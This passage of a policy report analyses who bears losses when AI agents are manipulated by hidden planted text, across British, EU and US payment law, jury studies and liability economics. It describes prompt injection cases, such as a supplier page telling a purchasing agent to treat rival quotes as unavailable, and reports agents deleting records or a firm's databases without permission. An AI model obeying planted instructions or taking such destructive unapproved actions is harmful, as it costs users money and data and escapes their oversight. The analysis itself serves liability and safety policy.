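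In variant A, the consumer's claim depends on who "initiates" the payment. If the agent is just a tool, the consumer initiated the payment by clicking "approve", and the bank owes nothing. The consumer could argue that the vendor initiated it and had no authority to pay a fraudster. But the definition also excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access to the account. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives someone access remains liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank to stop. So the consumer probably loses on either view. The consumer would have a stronger claim if the content author had used the agent to steal the bank password and then made the payment directly, because access obtained by fraud does not count as access the consumer gave.

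Most business transfers, and consumers' traditional wire transfers, fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. The customer generally bears the loss, even from an order that nobody authorised, if the bank and customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable *security procedure*, such as a code or a call back, and the bank follows it in good faith. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the criminal did not get in through the customer's own staff or systems. This would be hard to prove if the criminal got in through an AI agent with access to the firm's account, because the agent is part of those systems.

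A receiving bank may also rely on an account number without checking the name. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a manufacturer received an email with false bank details for a supplier and sent about $559,000 to a fraudster's account at the credit union. The trial judge ordered the credit union to pay, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision because the credit union had not actually known that the name and number didn't match.

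A House committee advanced bills on 30 June that would give banks more flexibility to combat payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026).

### Can the supplier demand a second payment?

When the bank owes nothing, the payer and the real supplier often go to court over who must bear the loss. American judges have tended to place it on whoever was better able to prevent the fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford*, the appeals court sent the case back for findings on that question.

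Other courts have put the whole loss on one party. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2014), a buyer received two conflicting sets of bank details and sent $570,000 to the second without calling the seller. The court held that the buyer had the better chance to discover the fraud and still owed the price. In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a lawyer knew that someone had tried to redirect his client's $63,000 settlement but didn't warn the other side, which then paid the fraudster. The court held that the client could not demand the money again.

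In variant A, a consumer who received a false invoice from the supplier's hacked account has a stronger case if the supplier knew of the break-in. The cases favour the supplier if it had nothing to do with the false invoice. The agent may weaken the consumer's position. If the agent had earlier invoices with the old account number, the supplier can argue that the consumer, like the buyer in *Arrow*, held conflicting details, even though no human had read them. The agent's vendor may be best able to prevent the loss, but it is not a party to the debt between consumer and supplier, so the consumer would have to sue it separately under whatever terms of service apply.

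### What agent-payment systems record

Card payments raise a similar problem. According to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), card systems assume that the person presenting the card is the cardholder or someone else holding it, and make no provision for software acting on an absent cardholder's instructions. Cardholders can often dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, even if they approved it. They can't use that ground if hidden text caused the purchase but an honest shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

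Several companies have built systems that record what an agent may do. In 2025 Mastercard introduced special payment tokens for agents, and Visa introduced a protocol that lets shops recognise an agent by its digital signature. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed a token that works only for a particular seller and amount. These measures limit what a hijacked agent can spend, but none of them shows whether the agent made a purchase because of text a stranger wrote.

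Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's approval in more detail. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, backed it at launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop signs the contents of the order, and the agent then prepares two *mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment. The user sees and signs both on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on deterministic code rather than a language model because the protocol treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

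If AP2 covered the payment in variant A, the payee shown to the consumer would come from a source that the hidden text could not change. But AP2 is built around purchases from shops, not emailed invoices. A signature also proves only who signed, so a fraudster who sets up as a merchant can still sign a false order.

The user can also sign limits in advance and let the agent buy alone. The agent then signs the final order with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check that the order falls within those limits. Hidden text could still steer the agent to a bad purchase that meets every limit.

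In a dispute, AP2's signed records are supposed to show what the user and each company saw. They help a user whose screen omitted something important, but they help the bank or shop more often, because a signed mandate is much better evidence of consent than a click on "Pay invoice 4471". AP2 does not cover how disputes are resolved. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an earlier version included an illustrative table of who might be liable, which distinguished wrong purchases the user had approved from those the user had not. If a payment network adopted that distinction without considering what the user saw, approval would count against the user almost automatically.

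### Variant A under the three systems

The table assumes a bank transfer within one country and a consumer who approved a summary prompt.

| Law | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The banks refund £7,900 to £8,000 | The consumer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear and specific warning from the bank |
| EU, current directive | The consumer loses €8,000 | The bank failed to check the payee's name, or the consumer never consented in the agreed form |
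| EU, new regulation | The consumer loses €8,000 | A court decides that the content author "modified" the payment |
| United States | The consumer loses $8,000 | A court decides that someone without authority or access from the consumer initiated the payment |

If the British bank deducts the full £100 excess, it and the receiving bank each pay £3,950. The vendor that designed the approval prompt pays nothing under the scheme, however poor the design. To recover money from the vendor, a bank would need another legal basis for suing it.

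Showing full details in the approval prompt would change these results less than it would change a negligence claim. The British consumer would usually still get a refund, and the American consumer would still bear the loss. The details would matter most in the EU, where a consumer who had seen the account number would find it hard to argue that they had consented only to a payment to the supplier's account.

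### Would refunds work for other harms?

Britain's scheme compensates people even though they approved the payment. A similar rule for AI agents could require vendors to refund certain losses from prompt injection, up to a limit, and require the model provider to contribute a share, as the receiving bank does in Britain. The user would not have to prove a defect or fault, and the vendor could refuse only if the user had been grossly negligent.

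The main argument for such a rule is that it gives companies a reason to prevent losses their customers would otherwise bear. Frontier Economics found that the value of APP scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the scheme began. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Receiving banks may have acted because they now had to pay half, but the evaluators could not isolate the scheme's effect because it applied to every firm at once.

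The scheme is also expensive. Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, told Payment Expert (2026) that it was "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". But Frontier Economics later estimated that the scheme had reduced fraud, and by more than the £44 million to £56 million a year it adds to payment firms' costs. Some criminals may have switched to international transfers, though, which the scheme doesn't cover. Losses on those rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

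The British data so far show no sign that people stop being careful when they expect a refund, which is the usual objection to refunds. Banks rejected only 2% of claims for lack of care in the first quarter of 2026, and confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of claims by value. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because banks told the evaluators that the standard of caution is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Also, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the scheme, so it could hardly have made most people less careful. A vendor that advertised a refund guarantee might see a larger change. An excess would leave users with some reason to look at the screen, and most people would rather not lose their money or files even if they are compensated later.

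Payment losses are also unusually easy to refund, because the amount is certain and records at two banks show where the money went. In variant B, the vendor would have to decide whether the consumer needed 3,000 to restore the photos, and some users might delete their own files and blame the agent. A reliable log of the agent's actions would mostly solve the second problem. Refunding restoration costs up to a fixed limit therefore seems workable, although a small vendor might not be able to pay every claim at once after a widespread attack.

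The model fits variant C badly because the customers who bear the loss never approved anything, so there is no approval to overlook. Their losses may also appear months later and be hard to trace to one leak. A fixed payment to each affected customer might still help with small losses, but only if they could still sue for larger ones.

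## How do jurors divide the blame between the user and the maker?

A refund scheme can pay victims without deciding who was more to blame, but if an American consumer takes the vendor to trial, the jury will usually have to assign each side a percentage of the fault. Nobody appears to have tested how jurors treat a user who approved an action that hidden text had shaped. The closest evidence is a November 2026 experiment with mock jurors and a 2025 verdict against the carmaker Tesla.

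### Where does blame for the AI go?

For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and taught them a simplified version of the negligence test. Each participant then judged two of four scenarios, all involving an AI system and a loss of $100,000. In one, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later gave excerpts to strangers. In another, a scammer used a cloned voice to convince a man that kidnappers had taken his wife. In a third, a man with kidney disease followed a chatbot's diet and a friend's advice to fast.

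The fourth scenario, about lost data, is the closest to variant B. An electronics shop owner shared a website server with a neighbour who ran a restaurant. The shop owner managed the server but had not labelled the files or used the free backup feature, although the server company had twice recommended both. The restaurant owner gave an AI agent the password and asked it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The agent found the server full, assumed that order records more than a week old were irrelevant, and deleted them without asking. Most of the records belonged to the shop, whose owner sued the neighbour and the company that had developed and deployed the agent.

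In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) had given the AI some fault at least once. In the data-loss scenario, one participant gave the agent 65% of the fault because it had deleted the records "without checking with anyone first".

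If the law treated the AI like the deployer's employee or product, the deployer would take on all of the AI's share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when some of that share goes to the victim or the user instead. They measure leakage in two ways and illustrate both with three participants. In their first answers about the leaked novel, all three assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their second answers differed.

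| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Leakage, broad measure | Leakage, strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | No | No |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Yes | No |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | Yes | Yes |

Under the broad measure, blame leaks if the victim's or the user's share rises by more than a small margin. P167 moved all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer, so nothing leaked. P099 scaled the other three parties' shares up to 100% in the same proportion, which added 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user. The strict measure allows for this rescaling and counts only increases beyond it. P033 gave the victim 25%, while rescaling would have given about 12%. P033 also gave the deployer less than before, even though the share of the deployer's AI had to be reassigned.

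Blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73%) by the broad measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the strict one. Of the 71 answers, 31 raised only the user's share, 23 raised only the victim's, and 17 raised both. The broad figure is less worrying than it sounds, because American courts often rescale shares as P099 did when one party cannot pay. P099's answer is therefore hardly evidence of bias against the user. Strict leakage is more troubling, but it appeared in only about 7% of all valid answers, because most participants had given the AI no fault. No comparison group repeated the task with the AI still included, so some of the changes may have come from participants reconsidering their answers.

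In all four scenarios the user and the victim are different people, as in variant C. In variants A and B they are the same person, so any blame jurors assign to that person, as user or as victim, reduces their compensation.

### Do jurors change their answers when they see the money?

In the third round, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator updated the sums as they typed. About a third learned only rules under which the sums change gradually. The others learned a rule with a threshold: contributory negligence, the 50% bar, joint and several liability, or a version of it that applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

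Few participants changed the legal outcome. Of 258 answers, 10 (3.9%) crossed the threshold the participant had learned about, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among people who had not learned of one. Nine of the ten changes favoured the victim. In the data-loss scenario, one participant cut the shop owner's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the 50% bar, and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's share for the leaked novel from 10% to 51% by assuming that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe, which the scenario does not say. Nobody who crossed a threshold acknowledged the rule or its financial effect when explaining the change, according to the researchers.

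Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts suggested that jurors respond to thresholds. This may be compatible with the mock-jury result. Best and Donohue compared different states, whose cases may have differed in other ways. The mock jurors could see their previous answers, which may have encouraged consistency, and many started too far from a threshold to cross it with a small change. When Nguyen and colleagues combined all four rules, they did find a slight shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.3 to 7.6.

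They propose a narrow exception for American states where each defendant normally owes only its own share. Two or more parties that carelessly deployed or used generative AI would be jointly and severally liable if their unintentional acts caused a single indivisible loss. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for spills of hazardous substances. If the user in the novel scenario had no money, then under P033's percentages the exception would let the novelist collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. The novelist would still not recover the other $25,000, which P033 attributed to the novelist's own fault.

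In the running case, the exception could help the customers in variant C if the small firm went bankrupt. But the vendor could argue that the exception doesn't apply because the content author caused the loss intentionally. Consumers in variants A and B would gain little, since their own share of the blame would still reduce the award.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a wealthy but innocent deployer pay. The experiment gives this some support, because only two participants who learned the ordinary joint and several rule raised a deployer's fault from zero. But the scenarios left out whether the user could pay, so the experiment was only a weak test of whether jurors would invent fault.

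### A driver who was supposed to be watching

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a real jury had to divide blame between a human supervisor and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

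Angulo and Benavides Leon's family argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it let McGee use the system on an unsuitable road, did too little to make him pay attention, and did not brake for objects outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) blamed McGee entirely in a post-trial motion. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and had not read the company's warnings. He also admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

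On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Reuters (2025) reported compensatory damages of $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant, and Tesla did not have to cover his share. The jurors also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. They evidently thought the driver was mostly to blame and that the company had still behaved very badly.

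Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the judgment would make manufacturers insure people against reckless customers and would discourage new safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share, according to Electrek. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

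If a jury divided the blame in variant C the same way, and each party owed only its own share, the vendor would owe the customers 13,200 and the small firm would owe them 26,800. In variant A, the same percentages would leave the consumer with nothing under Florida's 51% bar, because the consumer would be 67% at fault for approving the payment. Angulo could still claim Tesla's third because he had done nothing wrong.

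Vendors should not assume that users will get McGee's 67%, though. He could have seen the danger by looking up, so he is more like a user who approved a full prompt without reading it than one who saw only a summary.

A vendor's advertising could also weaken its case. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the court's pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A vendor that advertises its agent as needing no supervision will have trouble persuading jurors that the user should have supervised it more carefully.

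### Does the nearest human absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. An indicator on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. A prompt that summarizes an AI agent's action can mislead a user in much the same way.

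Elish's evidence consists of case histories. Awad and colleagues tested a related idea in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020) by asking people about hypothetical cases in which a human and an automated system shared the driving and the car killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to make shared driving safe.

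*Benavides* fits that pattern, since the jury found both the driver and the car's maker at fault and gave the driver twice as much of the blame. It is weaker support for Elish, because the driver, McGee, had real control over the car and was reaching for his phone at 62 mph, so he may have deserved a large share. Nguyen and colleagues' results support her only in part. Some participants moved the AI's share of the blame to the user, but others moved it to the victim, who in two of the scenarios had no dealings with the AI.

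Other research suggests that people can be harder on machines and companies. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in the same difficult situations. Their study compared humans and automated systems driving separate cars, whereas the study by Awad and colleagues looked at a human and an automated system sharing one car. This may explain the different results. An approved action is more like shared driving, because the agent proposes it and the user allows it.

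Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. They also cite Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were more suspicious of injured people. A consumer suing a vendor could face both attitudes from the same jury.

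### What might an approval change?

The four scenarios in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment do not include a user approving an action or an AI system obeying planted text. The agent in the data-loss scenario never asks for permission. The kidnapping scenario involves a criminal, but he deceives a person directly, and participants could not assign him any of the fault. The experiment therefore cannot show how much approving an action adds to a user's blame, or how much blame would shift from the other parties to the author of malicious content.

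The experiment used the Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory under which blame for unintentional harm depends on whether someone caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Among parties who had unintentionally caused the harm, the one with more of the other two factors received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% if the same shares were assigned at random. Approving an action gives the user a clear causal role, but only a full prompt gives them much ability to prevent the loss. An informed guess is that jurors, if they reason as the model predicts, will blame the user more after a full prompt and the vendor more after a summary.

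Real jurors may find this harder, because the researchers told participants in one-line statements who could have prevented each loss, which the two sides would dispute at a trial. The participants also all had university degrees, judged short written cases alone and heard no lawyers or witnesses. A more useful experiment would show groups of jurors the same case of a fraudulent payment, change only what the approval prompt displayed, and let them discuss the case before dividing the blame.

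## Which rule for sharing the loss would prevent the most harm?

Jurors decide who was to blame for a past loss, while economists who study liability look for the rule that would lead people to prevent future losses at a reasonable cost. These economists often start with a formula from a case about a sunken barge.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. The case arose in January 1944, when a tug's crew adjusted the lines holding a row of barges in New York harbour and the row broke loose. One barge hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. The barge owner's attendant had left 21 hours earlier without a good excuse.

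Hand applied the formula to the barge's owner, who had suffered the loss, as the user has in variants A and B. The owner still recovered the full loss from the hole, because an attendant on board would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose. It recovered only two thirds of the loss from the sinking, because an attendant could have called nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. Likewise, a user should receive less compensation only for losses that checking would have prevented.

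### What does each precaution save?

Suppose that one attack succeeds in every 1,000 approvals and causes a loss of 8,000, as in variant A. For every 1,000 approvals, a vendor safeguard costs 200 and prevents 80% of the loss, while careful checking takes users time worth 500 and prevents 30%.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
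| Careful checking only | 500 | 5,600 | 6,100 |
| Safeguard only | 200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Both | 700 | 1,120 | 1,820 |

Under Hand's test, each precaution is worth taking if it is the only one. But once the safeguard is in place, only 1,600 of the loss remains, so checking saves only 480, which is less than it costs. A court that ignored the safeguard would find users careless for skipping a check that was not worth making.

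That result is fragile, because the two best totals differ by only 20. Each of these changes would reverse it on its own.

| Assumption | Checking becomes worthwhile if |
|---|---|
| An attack costs 8,000 | It costs more than about 8,333 |
| The safeguard stops 80% of the loss | It stops 79% or less |
| Checking stops 30% of the loss | It stops more than 31.25% |
| Checking costs 500 | It costs less than 480 |

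Larger changes are realistic. At 20 an hour, checking each approval for 90 seconds costs 500. If a full prompt let users make the same check in five seconds, the cost would fall to about 28. Users could also check only payments to new accounts. If those made up a tenth of approvals and included every attack, checking would cost 50 and still save 480.

The arithmetic also assumes that users notice the same proportion of attacks with or without the safeguard. Checking saves nothing if users notice only crude frauds that the safeguard already blocks, but it could save up to 1,600 if they notice the attacks it misses.

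An agent can also repeat its mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above market price before anyone reviews them. If the agent in variant A saved the false bank details and used them for a second invoice of the same size, the loss would double and checking would save 960.

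The vendor's duty to add the safeguard hardly depends on the exact figures, because the safeguard saves 4,480 and costs 200 even if users already check carefully. The user's duty to check, however, depends on nearly all of the figures.

### Who needs a reason to take care?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing accident losses on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have avoided them at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that judges hold strictly liable whichever party was in the best position to make Hand's calculation and act on it, rather than repeat the calculation themselves. A vendor fits this description well because it has the attack data and approval records and controls the software.

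The economist Mario Rizzo doubted that courts have enough information to identify the cheaper cost avoider in a changing world, as *The Economics of Strict Liability* explains. He preferred to hold defendants strictly liable for the harm they cause, so that courts wouldn't have to identify that party. His doubt has some force when a court has to choose between the vendor and the model provider, but less when the vendor could have displayed an account number that the consumer never saw.

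Shavell (2008) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that when both sides can prevent an accident, several rules can produce the same precautions. Under negligence, companies take enough care to escape liability, and victims take care because they will bear any remaining losses. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, victims take care to keep their claims, and companies take care because they will have to pay careful victims. Strict liability without that defence gives victims no financial reason to be careful. These results hold only if courts set the right standard of care.

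The next table applies those rules to the worked example, first with slow checking and then with the five-second check that a full prompt might allow. It leaves out legal costs.

| Rule | Total if checking costs 500 | Total if checking costs 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The user bears every approved loss | 6,100 | 5,628 |
| The vendor pays only if it was negligent | 1,800 | 1,348 |
| The vendor pays unless the user was careless | 1,800 | 1,348 |
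| The vendor always pays | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The top row assumes that customers cannot tell which agents have the safeguard, so a vendor gains nothing by adding it. Shavell points out that customers who fully understand a product's risks pay less for risky products, which gives sellers an incentive to improve safety even without liability. Few people know how often their agent follows hidden instructions, so this incentive is probably weak.

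The two middle rules lead to the same precautions, but under negligence, users bear the remaining loss if the vendor was careful. Shavell explains that companies then do too much of a risky activity, because they don't pay for the harm that careful conduct still causes. A vendor might, for example, add payment powers to a product that barely needs them. Strict liability corrects this but gives users less reason to limit how often they use the agent, and none of these rules fully corrects both the vendor's incentives and the user's.

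The table also assumes that users respond to the threat of losing compensation. Someone approving the fortieth prompt of the day is probably not thinking about a future lawsuit, whereas a vendor facing hundreds of claims will notice what they cost. This is another reason to put most of the financial pressure on the vendor, though other companies need some too. *Data Governance* warns that if several parties can reduce a harm, any party that isn't liable for it will invest too little in preventing it. The paper argues that current rules expose the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designers of the component that caused the error.

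### How do the proposals treat an approval?

Mo and colleagues would give the approving user a substantial share. In their example, an agent misunderstands an instruction to make a phone call. The agent is the "driver" and takes the largest share. The user is the "approver" and must also bear consequences for not spotting the mistake in time. The company is a "contributor" and may be liable if obvious flaws in its algorithms had severe results.

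Dividing the loss by fault would give users a reason to stay alert, but software cannot pay its share. Suppose a court assigned 50% of the fault to the agent, 30% to the user and 20% to the company. If it then removed the agent and scaled up the other shares in proportion, the user would have 60% of the fault and would recover nothing in a state that bars recovery at 51% or more. The companies that built the agent should bear its share.

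Yao would have courts use the agent's log to classify the harmful step. They would check whether the user had set a goal, whether the agent's subgoals and tool calls connected that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether a high-risk step went ahead without confirmation. Paying the fraudster in variant A was a bad way of pursuing a goal the consumer did set. Yao distinguishes this from "autonomous drift", in which the agent pursues a new aim that it never presented to the user. He would hold the developer strictly liable for that drift. Variant C is harder to classify because sending customer records to a stranger served none of the employee's goals, but the agent did present the message for approval.

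Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require developers to do four things:

- describe any high-risk action and obtain confirmation before the agent takes it
- show the sources and uncertainty behind a recommendation
- check from time to time that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- keep tamper-evident logs.

"Pay invoice 4471" arguably describes the action, but it doesn't show where the account number came from. None of Yao's four cases involves text planted by a stranger, so the standard must also require the description to come from software that the hidden text cannot influence. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard and that users may get used to confirmations and stop reading them.

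*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes *certified delegation* for disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity. A platform would have to admit a user's agent if the agent met verifiable requirements, such as explicit authorisation that the user can withdraw, audit records and risk controls. The platform could exclude agents that did not meet them. An agent would need the user's approval to qualify, but approval alone would not be enough.

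In Zhang and Xu's economic model, users can invest in specifying their preferences and monitoring the agent, agent providers in reliable authorisation controls, and platforms in authentication and fraud detection. A legislature could make each party liable for losses caused by failures in its own tasks, such as a bank ignoring a mismatched payee name or a vendor's agent exceeding its permissions. Everyone able to prevent harm would then have a reason to do so. However, a new attack can defeat an agent that passed its tests last month, so a certificate should count as evidence of care but not give immunity from liability.

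Under strict liability backed by insurance, the user's approval would hardly matter, because the vendor would pay unless the user had been dishonest or perhaps grossly negligent. British banks refund deceived customers in much the same way. Yao thinks strict liability compensates victims better where evidence of the interaction is genuinely unavailable. But he warns that insurance may weaken the incentive to be careful unless liability depends on safeguards like those in his standard.

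Under a narrower rule, approving an action could reduce the user's compensation only if the prompt had shown the information that mattered to the decision. For a payment, that means a full prompt that also points out any change since the last payment. *Operational Agency* supports a similar approach, measuring a user's culpability against the risks the user knew or could have known about. It would still require developers to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

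The worked example supports combining this last rule with strict liability. The vendor would pay by default, and a user would lose part of the compensation only for ignoring a clear prompt. This encourages the safeguard in every case, and users have to check only when the prompt makes checking easy. Vendors might try to shift the blame by filling the screen with details, so courts should look for evidence that ordinary users notice the important ones.

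### Which records would each rule need?

According to *Data Governance*, any liability rule depends on having a record that links an agent's sources to its decisions and actions. The proposals differ in how much of that record they need.

| Rule | Main records | Who would usually hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues' shares by role | The instruction and the approval | The vendor |
| Yao's standard | Instructions, tool calls, permissions, approvals and system state | The vendor or the developer |
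| Certified delegation | Authorisations, withdrawals and compliance tests | The vendor, the platform and the certifier |
| Strict liability with insurance | Proof that the agent caused the loss, and safety data for setting premiums | The vendor and the insurer |
| Approval counts only after an informative prompt | The exact screen and the source of each detail | The vendor |

The vendor holds most of the evidence under every rule, even though it is often the most likely defendant. Yao would address this conflict by standardizing log formats, documenting the chain of custody, and letting courts draw conclusions from missing records. Vendors could also send each user a copy of every important approval when the user gives it.

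Complete logs can put privacy at risk, because an agent's record of everything it read may include the user's private emails and other people's data. Zhang and Xu require both auditability and collecting as little data as possible, which can conflict. A rule that depends mainly on what the screen showed needs a smaller record than Yao's rule does.

### Will insurers cover these losses?

Insurance can preserve a vendor's incentive to be careful if the premium depends on the vendor's precautions. In the worked example, the safeguard reduces expected claims from 8,000 to 1,600, so an insurer that could verify the safeguard might reduce the premium by up to 6,400. Shavell explains that if an insurer cannot observe how careful its customers are, full cover would leave them little reason to prevent losses. In that case, policies typically cover only part of the loss.

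Insurers are moving away from policies that cover AI risks without mentioning them, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'*. They are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a loss may not be covered by any of them. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* predicts that insurers will scrutinize agents in particular and may exclude more of the losses agents cause.

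Insurers have not settled on one approach. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that, according to the British insurer Beazley, companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks. But some insurers were discussing exclusions for a failure in one AI model that causes losses at many organisations at once. Others might not treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a cyber event. In a prompt injection case, the policyholder would argue that a stranger had attacked the agent. The insurer might reply that nobody broke in and that the user approved the action.

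Businesses already face this problem with losses like the one in variant B. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's databases and backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The newest surviving copy was three months old. No attack or malware was involved, so a policy that covers only intrusions might not pay.

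The small firm in variant C could face a different objection. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) describes insurers refusing to cover leaks in which employees voluntarily gave data to unapproved AI tools, on the grounds that this was gross negligence or a failure to maintain promised security controls. The comparison is weak because the employee in variant C used an agent the firm had chosen and did not mean to disclose anything. Still, an insurer might argue that the click made the transfer voluntary.

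Vendors and their customers may also dispute who is at fault. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report in which AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, expects customers to blame developers and developers to blame the customers' settings. Strict liability for vendors would prevent some of these disputes. Compulsory insurance would work only if insurers agreed to cover attacks that hit thousands of users at once.

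### What are the objections to making vendors pay?

Users who expect compensation may become careless. In the worked example, this carelessness does no harm once the safeguard is in place, because slowly checking each action is not worth the time. When a clear prompt makes checking quick, users who ignore the prompt would lose part of their compensation.

Prices would also rise. A vendor that pays for the remaining losses has to recover 1.80 per approval, compared with 0.20 for the safeguard alone. Users as a group already bear the other 1.60, but those losses fall on a few people. Legal costs are a more serious concern. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar victims receive. At that rate, compensating 1,600 through the courts would cost another 1,600 and raise the total from 1,800 to 3,400. Automatic refunds for small,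 well-documented losses would avoid much of this extra cost.

Shavell himself, writing with Mitchell Polinsky, concluded that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. Hylton (2013) cites their article and a reply by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky. Polinsky and Shavell's argument relies partly on customers avoiding unsafe products. It is less convincing for agents, because customers can rarely see how well an agent resists hidden text.

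Small vendors may struggle with fixed costs. If the safeguard cost 200,000 a year regardless of use, it would pay for itself at about 31,250 approvals a year, or 86 a day. A vendor with fewer approvals could set a low spending limit or buy the safeguard from a larger company. Exempting small vendors altogether would be a mistake, because companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. Compulsory insurance would help, and so might the exception that Nguyen and colleagues propose, which would let victims collect from another liable company.

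Vendors also cannot easily predict how much they will owe. If one malicious email reaches 10,000 users, 1% of their agents obey it and half of the affected users approve the action, the vendor owes 400,000 for variant A's loss. A limit on each claim and a published list of what approval prompts must show would make the risk easier to insure. Vague standards make the risk harder to predict. Shavell notes that when courts judge care inaccurately, companies may take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found negligent. A vendor might therefore ask users to approve every action.

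*Data Governance* models why that would be wasteful, assuming that a reviewer catches every error and that unreviewed errors spread. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about 0.3 times the cost of reviewing it, people should review only about a fifth of the agent's actions. If it is 0.8 times the cost, they should review more than nine tenths. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured these quantities for real agents.

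### Can someone be responsible for an outcome they could not have seen?

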